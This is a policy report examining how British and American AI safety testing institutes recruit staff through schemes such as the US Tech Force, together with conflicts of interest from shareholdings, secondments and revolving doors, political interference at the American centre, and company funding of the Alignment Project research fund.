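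The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advertises the jobs, tests applicants' technical skills, reviews their CVs and interviews them. Applicants who pass go onto a "shared certificate", a list from which any participating agency can hire. The hiring agency chooses the person, sets the work and pays the salary from its own budget.

AISI's own staff interview the people they will work with, whereas OPM screens candidates for dozens of teams whose work it doesn't do. A manager who doubts OPM's judgement will test the candidate again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* found that in earlier shared hiring rounds, agencies that screened candidates two or three times created more work than recruiting separately would have. It proposes having experts from the hiring agencies help design the test.

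One of the two ways companies take part in the Tech Force is by nominating employees, usually engineering managers, who apply through a private link to a job announcement hidden from public searches. A nominee takes unpaid leave or resigns, becomes a full-time federal employee and can return to the company afterwards. Nominees can keep shares they have earned but not yet received. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* reported in May 2026 that the first nominee was about to start, at OPM itself, and that at least fifteen more were waiting for a placement. If all of them had started by November, they would have made up about 3 per cent of the people at work. The Tech Force borrows very few company staff and mainly recruits young engineers in the ordinary way.

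The other contribution is general support. By June 2026 the programme had 37 partner companies, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, but not Anthropic. OPM expects partners to provide training material and access to executives, and to help former fellows find private-sector jobs. NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump's ‘Tech Force’* reports that when reporters asked companies at the launch what they would do, most offered little beyond general interest. The companies have also promised fellows little, agreeing only to consider them for jobs.

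### Mostly modernisation

OPM says the purpose of the Tech Force is to modernise the federal government. The listed projects include putting AI into use, building applications and improving old data systems. KTVZ reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, gave more specific examples at the launch: adding AI to drones and other weapons, building a platform for the government's new savings accounts for children and improving intelligence at the State Department. None of these would produce knowledge about the dangerous abilities or safeguards of AI models, so most of the Tech Force doesn't count as safety work by the test used here.

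Tech Force could still supply some safety staff. The legal research institute LawAI argues in *US Tech Force* that testing advanced models would fit the programme's broad aims, and that adding it to the project list might attract better applicants because few jobs outside government offer similar national security work. The Commerce Department can already appoint fellows to work on AI, including on "governance frameworks", and nothing in its rules appears to exclude CAISI. OPM does not seem to have published how many fellows, if any, work there.

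Money may limit the number of fellows more than the law does. Ten fellows at $150,000 each would cost CAISSI $1.5 million a year in salaries alone, 15 per cent of what it receives from Congress. OPM can exempt fellows from limits on an agency's staff numbers, but the exemption doesn't provide money for their salaries.

There is good evidence that technologists hired for short terms can improve public services. MeriTalk describes a 2025 study in the journal Health Affairs of four states that received help with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from the federal Medicaid agency and the US Digital Service. The Digital Service recruited technologists mainly from companies for two-year terms. Compared with other states, the four states' share of renewals completed automatically rose by 21.6 percentage points, and the share of people who lost coverage for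 procedural reasons, such as missing paperwork, fell by 8.3 points. Medicaid renewals are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a fixed-term tester improves knowledge of what an AI model can do.

### From a list of candidates to people at work

The Tech Force was supposed to place its first recruits by March 2026 and a full cohort of 1,000 by September. About 500 had started work by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* and Robles (2026), *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*.

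| 2026 | Candidates on OPM's lists | Hired | At work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about 717 | some offers made | no confirmed starts |
| May | no figure | about 200 | about 10 |
| June | 911 | about 250 | 60 to 100 |
| November | no figure | no figure | about 500 |

The April figure is the total of three lists described in FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. For June, FedScoop reports about 60 people at work, while Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reports 100. Both numbers came from OPM officials, perhaps on different days.

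Agencies had chosen roughly 200 people by May, but 190 of them had not yet started. Security clearance explains some of that wait. LawAI says clearance usually takes two to six months or more, depending on the level and on complications such as foreign business ties. The Defense Department's AI office has also named clearance as a problem for its own version of the programme. Managers at the housing department had chosen their recruits by May but were only then getting to the background checks. The department's chief information officer said he would hire 50 to 100 people if he could.

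Agencies can shorten the wait with interim clearances, which let recruits start while the full check continues. LawAI thinks agencies use them too little because they overestimate the risk that a recruit will fail the check. The caution is easier to understand at a body that tests whether a chatbot will help someone make anthrax, since a recruit could learn a lot in the first month. But checks on political appointees sometimes take only days or weeks, so at least part of the normal delay comes from queues and low priority.

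Britain's residence requirement for security clearance is another obstacle. AISI considers applicants of any nationality and sponsors them for SC-level vetting, but they should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. This might rule out a leading researcher in San Francisco. Class approvals speed up selection but don't remove the residence requirement.

Agencies' reluctance to hire also slowed the Tech Force. Between May and mid-June the number hired rose by only about 50, while hundreds of vetted candidates waited. On 2 June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies to use the existing lists before starting new searches and named funding confirmation, interview panels and the start of security checks among the causes of delay. Agencies had not planned for the fellows' salaries, Congress gave them no separate money for fellows, and the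 programme began partway through a budget year. Bordoloi (2026) reported that in August OPM told agencies to make technology recruitment a key part of their fiscal 2027 staffing plans and to use the Tech Force where it applied. The 2027 cohort may therefore face fewer budget problems than the first.

Some officials also blame veterans' preference, which gives people who served in the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring. OPM applies it to the Tech Force. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal cloud security programme, complained in a post that his team could not consider other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026). His agency briefly put him on leave after the post. The rule probably affects who gets the jobs more than how many people agencies hire,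 unless managers who can't hire the candidate they want hire nobody.

The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government closed in 2025, divided the work in much the same way. OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over the programme's last ten years, on average half of the finalists got no federal post. LawAI attributes this partly to slow hiring, which led finalists to take other jobs, and partly to an $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each person they hired. The fee is small compared with a salary, so if it did deter agencies, they must have been very sensitive to cost.

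The Tech Force may end up with a similar rate. The 500 people at work in November equal about 55 per cent of the 911 candidates on the June lists. The comparison is rough because some of the 500 were hired before June and others may have come from later lists. OPM says it will still reach 1,000. Anastasoff suggests testing any agency by whether it could hire an interested candidate within two months. On the published figures, few Tech Force agencies could have passed that test in the spring of 2026.

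Even 1,000 recruits would replace only a small part of the technology workforce the government has lost. Federal News Network reports a net loss of about 16,700 federal technology workers under the current Trump administration, so the 500 fellows replace about 3 per cent of that loss. The government needs technologists partly because it drove out talented people it already had, as the University of Michigan policy scholar Donald Moynihan put it to Nextgov/FCW. This weakens the programme's claim to additionality, because a fellow who fills a job that an experienced official left in 2025 adds less than a fellow in a new job.

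### When the two years end

Kupor argues that short terms are a better offer to young people, who he believes think in small steps and are not looking for a 40-year career. He told a House subcommittee that fellows who want to stay after two, three or four years would be welcome, according to FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people's approach to work*. The same article cites a Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 young workers in which stability was among the top three career goals. This is compatible with Kupor's view, because a person can want a secure job and still accept a two-year one if it leads to further work.

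Short terms can also keep an institute's knowledge of industry up to date. Amy Gleason, who runs the team that used to be the US Digital Service, says that after four years in government people no longer bring a private-sector perspective. A tester's knowledge of how AI companies build models probably goes out of date even sooner. Knowledge of how to run a testing programme lasts longer, though, and an institute loses it each time an experienced manager leaves. Fixed terms therefore suit specialists who bring in a new technique better than they suit the head of testing.

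American fellows' terms of employment don't match Kupor's welcome. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an appointment gives no right to further federal employment. A fellow who wants a permanent post in the regular civil service must normally compete for it with the general public, through a process that takes about 100 days. LawAI recommends that the president grant fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which would let an agency hire a qualified former fellow without a new competition. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have this eligibility. It usually lasts one to three years, and LawAI favours three so that a fellow could work for a company and then return to government.

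Congress is considering a similar change. In November 2026 James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, introduced a House bill to give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. A faster path would help only where an agency has a permanent post and the money to fund it. Money for temporary fellows is hard to find, which suggests that many agencies don't have both.

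Fixed-term staff are also easy to dismiss. When the Trump administration cut probationary and short-term workers in February 2025, it dismissed some Presidential Innovation Fellows, established technologists who join the government for a year. In 2026 it appointed seventeen new ones, two of them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where CAISSI began, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. An engineer deciding whether to resign from a company will notice both events. Unpaid leave reduces the risk because the engineer can return to the old job, but it also keeps the engineer tied to the company.

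AISI faces the same problem sooner. The Commission's pilot dates from 2024, so the earliest 24-month terms have probably begun to run out. Those of people hired in spring 2025 will end around spring 2027. To keep them permanently, AISI would normally have to hold an open competition, which the appointees might lose or not enter. Neither AISI nor the Commission appears to have published how many appointees stayed, returned to a company or went elsewhere. In the United States, the first Tech Force fellows started in May 2026, so there will be no comparable evidence before 2028 unless they leave early.

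## Conflicts of interest among borrowed and privately funded staff

An engineer who comes to a testing institute from an AI company can be honest and still make biased judgements. The bias may come from shares they still hold, a job they can return to, a salary from a company or donor with an interest in the result, or habits of thought picked up in the industry. One person may have all four problems, but they should be considered separately because a rule that deals with one often doesn't address the others. For instance, requiring engineers to sell their shares doesn't stop the prospect of returning to their old job from influencing them.

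### The rules and their gaps

American law is strictest about shares. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the official's own finances. A test of one company's model would probably count as such a matter. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of the official's spouse or minor child, or of an organisation that the official serves as a director or employee. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful. An official with a conflict can withdraw from the matter, sell the shares or ask for a waiver, which the agency may grant if it considers the interest too small to affect the official's work. Regulations also exempt small shareholdings, but only in publicly traded companies.

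Deferred compensation is the main difficulty, because staff can't sell shares they haven't yet received. The Tech Force expects its fellows to keep such packages, but LawAI notes that companies must check whether any part of each package has to be suspended during government service. Ethics offices also decide case by case, and their decisions may change when a fellow moves to a new project. LawAI thinks this will deter senior engineering managers most, since they have the most money at stake.

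Britain has no criminal offence like section 208. Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and their department decides whether they should sell shares, stay out of certain work or carry on as before. This is more flexible, but it depends on the judgement of a manager who may badly need the engineer and so be inclined to tolerate the conflict.

An official's future employment is harder to regulate. Section 208 applies when an official is negotiating with a prospective employer or already has an arrangement with one, and unpaid leave with a right to return is an arrangement. Federal ethics rules also normally keep officials, for a year after they leave an employer, out of matters in which that employer is a party. Neither rule covers the more common case of an engineer who has no arrangement but expects to look for work at one of a handful of AI companies in two years.

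Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, former officials must ask before taking certain outside jobs, and the government can impose a waiting period or restrict lobbying. Former ministers face similar rules. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. The committee that then ran the rules for former ministers could not have stopped him from taking the jobs, but it told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

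A waiting period probably protects secrets better in AI than in most industries, because details of an unreleased model lose much of their value when the next generation comes out. It does less to keep testers impartial, since a tester who hopes to join a company can still be lenient now and take the job after the wait.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on how often officials favour prospective employers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and mostly found the opposite. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies had tended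 to pursue their cases more aggressively, apparently because doing so demonstrated their skill to potential employers.

An AI tester looking for weaknesses is like the lawyer, because a developer would want to hire someone who can break its safeguards. The tester is more like the patent examiner when deciding how serious a weakness is, or whether the public should hear of it. Institutes could therefore let ambitious testers look for faults and give the final assessment to someone who isn't planning to leave.

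Section 209 forbids executive branch officials to accept pay from anyone but the government for their government work. British secondments in which the company pays the whole salary are routine, but the same arrangement in the US government could be a crime unless Congress had authorised it. Congress has let companies in the defence exchange keep paying the people they lend, and has exempted officials who serve without government pay and "special government employees", who work for at most 130 days a year. Officials may also stay in a former employer's pension or share plan, so section 209 doesn't require them to give up their shares.

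Conflicts of interest are especially hard to prevent when people serve part-time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer, who kept their company jobs. Recusal can keep such an officer away from contracts that involve the company, but it can't easily stop the officer from giving the army general advice to buy more of the kind of thing the company sells.

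No rule covers shared habits of thought. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators coming to see the world as the industry does because they identify with its people, respect their status or know them socially. AISI's leaders largely come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so they may share assumptions about which dangers matter and which tests are worth running. They could disclose every shareholding and still miss a danger that nobody in their circle takes seriously. Hiring people from other backgrounds and publishing methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them would help.

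### An engineer with shares tests a rival's model

Suppose an engineer takes two years' unpaid leave from a private AI company, A, to work at AISI for £145,000 a year. The engineer owns £400,000 of A's shares, and A has promised another £600,000 worth on the engineer's return. The salary is AISI's top rate below senior level, and the other figures are invented. AISI now wants the engineer to test an unreleased model from B, A's closest rival.

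If the engineer reports a serious weakness, B may delay its release by a month and lose customers to A. If that raised A's value by 2 per cent, the engineer would gain £20,000, about seven weeks' salary. The engineer could earn this without lying, because testers constantly decide whether to try one more line of attack, whether a half-useful answer counts as a success and whether to call a weakness serious or moderate. A slight bias in each of these decisions could change the report without leaving any sentence that a reviewer could show to be wrong.

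Disclosure helps only if AISI acts on it, for example by having a colleague without shares rescore the results. Selling shares would remove at most £400,000 of the £1 million, and only if A permits the sale, because private companies usually control when staff may sell and to whom. The engineer would still gain £12,000 on the promised shares from the same 2 per cent rise. Giving those up would cost the engineer more than four years of the AISI salary, and few people would take the job on those terms.

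The remaining option is recusal, and the American regulations recognise that shares in a competitor can create a conflict. In an example from the Office of Government Ethics, which writes them, a member of a drug advisory committee reviews a new lung cancer drug while owning shares in the maker of the only similar one. The member may take part, but only because the shares are publicly traded and worth $20,000, below the $25,000 limit for such cases. The engineer's interest in A is more than fifty times that limit, and the exemption would not cover a private company anyway. An American ethics office might still allow the test if it thought the effect on A too speculative.

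An institute has fewer testers available if staff who hold shares in one AI developer must also recuse themselves from testing its rivals' models. In a hypothetical team of ten testers, two hold shares in developer A, one in B, one in C and none in D. Under this rule, only the six without shares could test any of the four developers' models, including D's.

| Model under test | Testers left if shareholders avoid only their own company's models | Testers left if they also avoid rivals' models |
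|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 6 |

The wider rule removes the same four people from every test, and they probably know the most about how companies build models. Under the narrower rule nearly everyone can work, but the engineer from A is allowed to test B. A compromise would let shareholders build tools and design tests before anyone knows which model they will be used on, and leave the scoring to colleagues without a stake. An institute with a hundred technical staff could probably arrange this, but it would be much harder for one with a few dozen, like CAISSI.

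The current American leadership is inclined to accept more risk. In an interview with Fortune, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, did not dismiss the danger of conflicts but argued that government too often forgoes the benefits of outside experience because of a "modicum of risk". Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, reports that his main safeguard for the Tech Force is keeping former company staff away from procurement decisions. That is sensible for a programme that mostly modernises government systems, but it would not prevent conflicts in a testing centre, where the engineer from A could damage B without the government buying anything.

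### The accountants who advised on tax law

The closest British precedent comes from tax. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned the four largest accountancy firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. All four had lent staff to the government, and some of those staff had advised the Treasury on new tax legislation. The firms had expertise that the state lacked, including about four times as many specialists as the tax authority in transfer pricing (the prices that parts of a multinational company charge each other).

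In its report, *Tax avoidance: the role of large accountancy firms*, the committee found that secondees went back to their firms with the inside knowledge to spot loopholes in the new law and show clients how to use them. It considered the firms' relationship with government far too cosy. Its most concrete example was KPMG, whose staff had advised on the Patent Box, a lower tax rate on profits from patented inventions. KPMG then published a brochure that promoted its role and offered to help clients benefit.

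The firms replied that their secondees supplied technical knowledge, while ministers and officials decided policy. This fairly describes the secondees' formal position, but in tax law a great deal of money depends on technical detail. The brochure in the committee's evidence shows that KPMG sold its experience of government to clients, but not that any secondee shaped the law for a client's benefit or passed on a secret.

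Much the same risk applies to AI testing. An engineer who helps AISI design a test for dangerous abilities will return to their company knowing what the test measures and what it misses. The company could then train its next model to pass without making it any safer, perhaps without anyone intending to cheat. AISI can respond faster than the Treasury, because it can replace a test in weeks, whereas Parliament usually changes tax law once a year. It would have to assume that a secondee's employer knows about every test the secondee has worked on.

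The accountants returned to their jobs, as secondees are supposed to, so selling shares or a waiting period would not have solved the problem. The more practical remedy is to restrict what secondees work on. For example, a department can ask an accountant to explain how companies organise their patents without asking the same person to comment on the draft law.

### Fellows paid for by companies and donors

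Some companies and donors pay for government staff without lending their own people. In July 2025 the British government announced an Open-Source AI Fellowship, for which Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fellows were to spend a year inside government from January 2026, building tools with openly available AI models. The fellowship is meant to improve public services, not AI safety, but the same structure could just as easily pay for safety testers.

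Meta does not employ the fellows, so they have no Meta manager to please and no job there to return to. Meta still has an interest in their work, because its Llama models were among those the government suggested they might use, and officials who learn to build on one company's models may keep choosing them. For Meta, a million dollars is a small price for becoming familiar to a government. The government can own and change tools built on open models without depending on a single supplier, and it might have wanted that benefit even if Meta had paid nothing.

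In the United States the argument has mostly been about Congress, which sections 208 and 209 do not cover. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and was known for its concern about catastrophic risks from AI.

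Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention to remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that licensing rules for advanced AI, which some people in the same network favoured, would protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. Horizon replied that its funders had no say in choosing or placing fellows and that it did not tell fellows which policies to support.

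Two months later Politico reported on a second programme. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, had sent it six AI fellows with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. This time the funders were companies that Congress was thinking of regulating. In a defence much like Horizon's, the association said the companies had no influence over the selection of fellows or their work.

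The defence deals with only part of the objection. A funder that never speaks to a fellow still decides whether the programme exists and what kind of expert it looks for. If one donor pays for specialists in catastrophic risk and nobody pays for specialists in discrimination, Congress will hear more about catastrophic risk, however independent each fellow is. But members of Congress direct their fellows and can ignore them, and an office without a fellow may get its technical advice from lobbyists. Congress closed its own technology research office in 1995. It could settle most of this dispute by paying the fellows itself, at trivial cost relative to the federal budget.

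The dispute has since spread to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported, citing documents the newspaper had obtained, that Jason Matheny used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. Both he and the staff had ties to a non-profit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic.

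The law was probably the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers some non-profits but not companies. If so, a company's investor could do indirectly what the company could not. But an official whose former employer once received a grant from an investor doesn't get richer when the investor's company does well, so section 208 would rarely apply. Donor influence is also very hard to prove, and nearly as hard to rule out, because donors tend to fund people who already agree with them and the staff may have favoured the policies before any money was involved.

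### From government into AI companies

Companies also hire people who have just left government, and in 2026 several such moves attracted attention.

| Person | Government role | Move in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, February |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser on AI at the White House | Head of a new policy team at OpenAI, June |
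| Paul Christiano | Adviser at the American testing centre | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, September |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army until August 2026 | Senior adviser at OpenAI, November |

These moves raise rather different concerns. Liddell had been out of the White House for five years when Anthropic appointed him, going by the date in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026), and no cooling-off rule lasts that long. Ball left government in 2025. As Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) notes, he often criticised both the government and the AI industry in public, which is unusual for someone seeking a job in that industry.

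Driscoll's move was the quickest. He left the army in August after disagreements with Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and about three months later OpenAI hired him to advise on national security and modernisation. His duties include advising public and private partners, according to *OpenAI наняла экс-министра армии США Дэна Дрисколла*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. American law generally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but it does not stop them from advising a company behind the scenes on how that department makes decisions. For most companies, that advice is a large part of a former official's value.

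The largest count comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes such moves. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 senior Biden administration officials who have joined the AI industry, defined broadly to include chip makers, consultancies and venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI. The list isn't limited to moves made in 2026. An American president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so 98 people would be about one in forty, though some on the list may have been career officials.

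Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues for the same group that companies make these hires to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The group is particularly worried that these people will return to power under the next Democratic president with friends, and perhaps shares, in the industry. It admits that the Trump administration pushed some of them out of government, but replies that they could have found work elsewhere. That reply is less convincing for an AI specialist than for a lawyer, because someone who has spent four years testing models has few potential employers outside the AI companies. A rule against joining those companies would deter good people from entering government.

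Few of these officials tested models, so the most important cases for AI safety come from the testing centre itself. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic the same year. Christiano's case is more unusual because he seems to have kept his government role. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, described his work at the centre in the present tense when it announced his appointment. He also joined the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI and became a non-voting observer on the board of its commercial arm.

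Under section 208, the financial interests of an organisation count as those of its directors, and the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Christiano therefore could not lawfully help the government test an OpenAI model without a waiver, and he might also have to stay out of tests of its rivals' models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he accepted the seat but doesn't mention his government post or any recusal. If he stays out of all such tests, the centre can make much less use of one of its best-known experts.

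His statement does not read as though ties to the industry have softened his views. He writes that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and he wants outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they can verify. But in an online discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a commenter who had also been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that such ties have led safety researchers, the commenter included, to act with less integrity. This is one person's view, but it is partly an account of their own behaviour, which ethics forms do not capture.

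### Collin Burns and the independence of the American centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, but he was out within days. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Hegseth had declared it a risk to the national security supply chain.

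The White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign days after he started the job. Some officials believed that the feud was the reason.

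The Commerce Department gave a blander account, telling The Daily Signal that it had "decided to move in a different direction" and had selected Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, adds that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Fall. The department's account and the press reports differ on whether Burns had really started, but they are compatible on the reason for the change, since the press reports give one and the department never did.

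Burns would have had a real conflict of interest as a director who had just left Anthropic. He might have had shares to sell, and the usual one-year rule would have required him to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, which were among the most important the centre had to assess. But none of the accounts mentions a failed ethics review or an attempt to agree terms of recusal. None gives his earlier work at OpenAI as a reason either, though an ethics rule would have applied equally to both former employers. According to press accounts, the objection was to Anthropic, with which the administration was quarrelling.

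Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce official said at the time that his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The department's April statement had praised the scientific leadership he would bring as the centre's next director and had not presented him as a stopgap. Arvind Raman, head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By early November the centre still had no permanent leader.

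Between the two departures, the government also restricted what the centre could publish. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. In May the White House had already made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre went on testing models for use inside government.

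There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the halt covered the centre's model assessments in general, including the kind that had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this point in a letter to the White House on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the role of the security agencies and asked that the centre be allowed to publish as much as possible, since other researchers build on its findings. The centre was still not publishing anything in November.

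OpenAI also lobbied for the centre and called for it to have more money and responsibility. A company has a stake in who tests its models. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that developers might find it harder to plan releases if security officials could declare a model risky, so OpenAI may have preferred the tester it knew. It may also have believed that the centre did good work, and outsiders could not distinguish between the two motives.

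In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, gives the official explanation as poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary had himself, six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. A few weeks after the October plan, two former officials described the arrangement as informal reporting to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

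Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Supporters answer that a centre close to the president might get more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. Both could happen. A centre with so little money and no director has little influence to lose, but test results are useful to the public only if people believe that nobody changed them before publication.

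The ethics rules deal with private interests, so they don't cover a president's wish to avoid an embarrassing result. Protection would have to come from Congress. Jay Obernolte's proposal to make the centre a permanent unit of the standards institute would make it harder to abolish, but permanence alone would not have saved Burns or the public reports. A law would also need to give the director a fixed term, allow dismissal only for stated reasons, and require the centre to publish its findings unless it can show that a particular detail is dangerous. Britain's institute has no obvious protection of this kind either. It answers to ministers, and its freedom to publish depends largely on their continued support.

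## Company money, computing power and model access

An AI company can support public safety research without lending staff to the government, by paying into a research fund, donating computing power or letting a public institute test a model before release. Ethics rules for officials don't cover this support, because nobody becomes an official. The company may still influence which questions researchers study and which models they can examine, particularly if it is free to withdraw its support.

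### How the Alignment Project works

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment and control. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. AISI does not appear to have published what most of the other funders gave, so outsiders can't tell how much of the £27 million is public money.

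The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How to apply* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent in a short proposal. AISI researchers called research sponsors judged its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their plans and budgets with a sponsor. A separate panel reviewed the full applications without the sponsors, who might have favoured projects they had helped to shape. A selection board made the final decisions.

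The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI's own researchers rejected about seven in eight applications before the independent panel read any. About six in ten of the shortlisted applications received grants.

Grants of £50,000 to £1 million cover all eligible costs, including salaries. If the whole £27 million were cash, the average grant would be £450,000. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, which is easier for a university than for a small charity that must cover the first month's wages itself. Grantees can also get computing credits and regular advice from an AISI researcher. They own what they produce, and the funders get a free, permanent licence to use it. Companies can apply too, but they may receive venture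 capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Limits on publication depend on the funder and are settled case by case.

In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of when a system should forget what it has learned about a user. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. The non-profit LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

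Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, founded LawZero and sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI says the advisers guide the direction of research rather than choose projects, and it told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. It does not seem to have explained how it handled Bengio's two roles. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, which is a good reason to publish who withdrew from which decision.

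The fund's second round has not happened. In February 2026 the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the round would open that summer. By August applications had closed, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) stated on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The website gives no reason.

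Staff time may be part of the explanation. If a sponsor spent three days on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, the shortlist alone took about 300 working days, well over a year for one researcher. AISI also typically holds monthly calls with grantees, or 720 calls a year for 60 projects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI should avoid overstretching its technical staff and should not become a research funder. Stopping the funding would be difficult because most of the projects were meant to last between six months and two years, and a laboratory that hired people for them will soon need to know where its next grant will come from.

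### Whether company money changes the research

OpenAI says that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it fund more vetted proposals. The timing supports this, since full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced the gift in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Most applicants therefore had no reason to write with OpenAI in mind. At the average grant size, the £5.6 million gift pays for about twelve projects.

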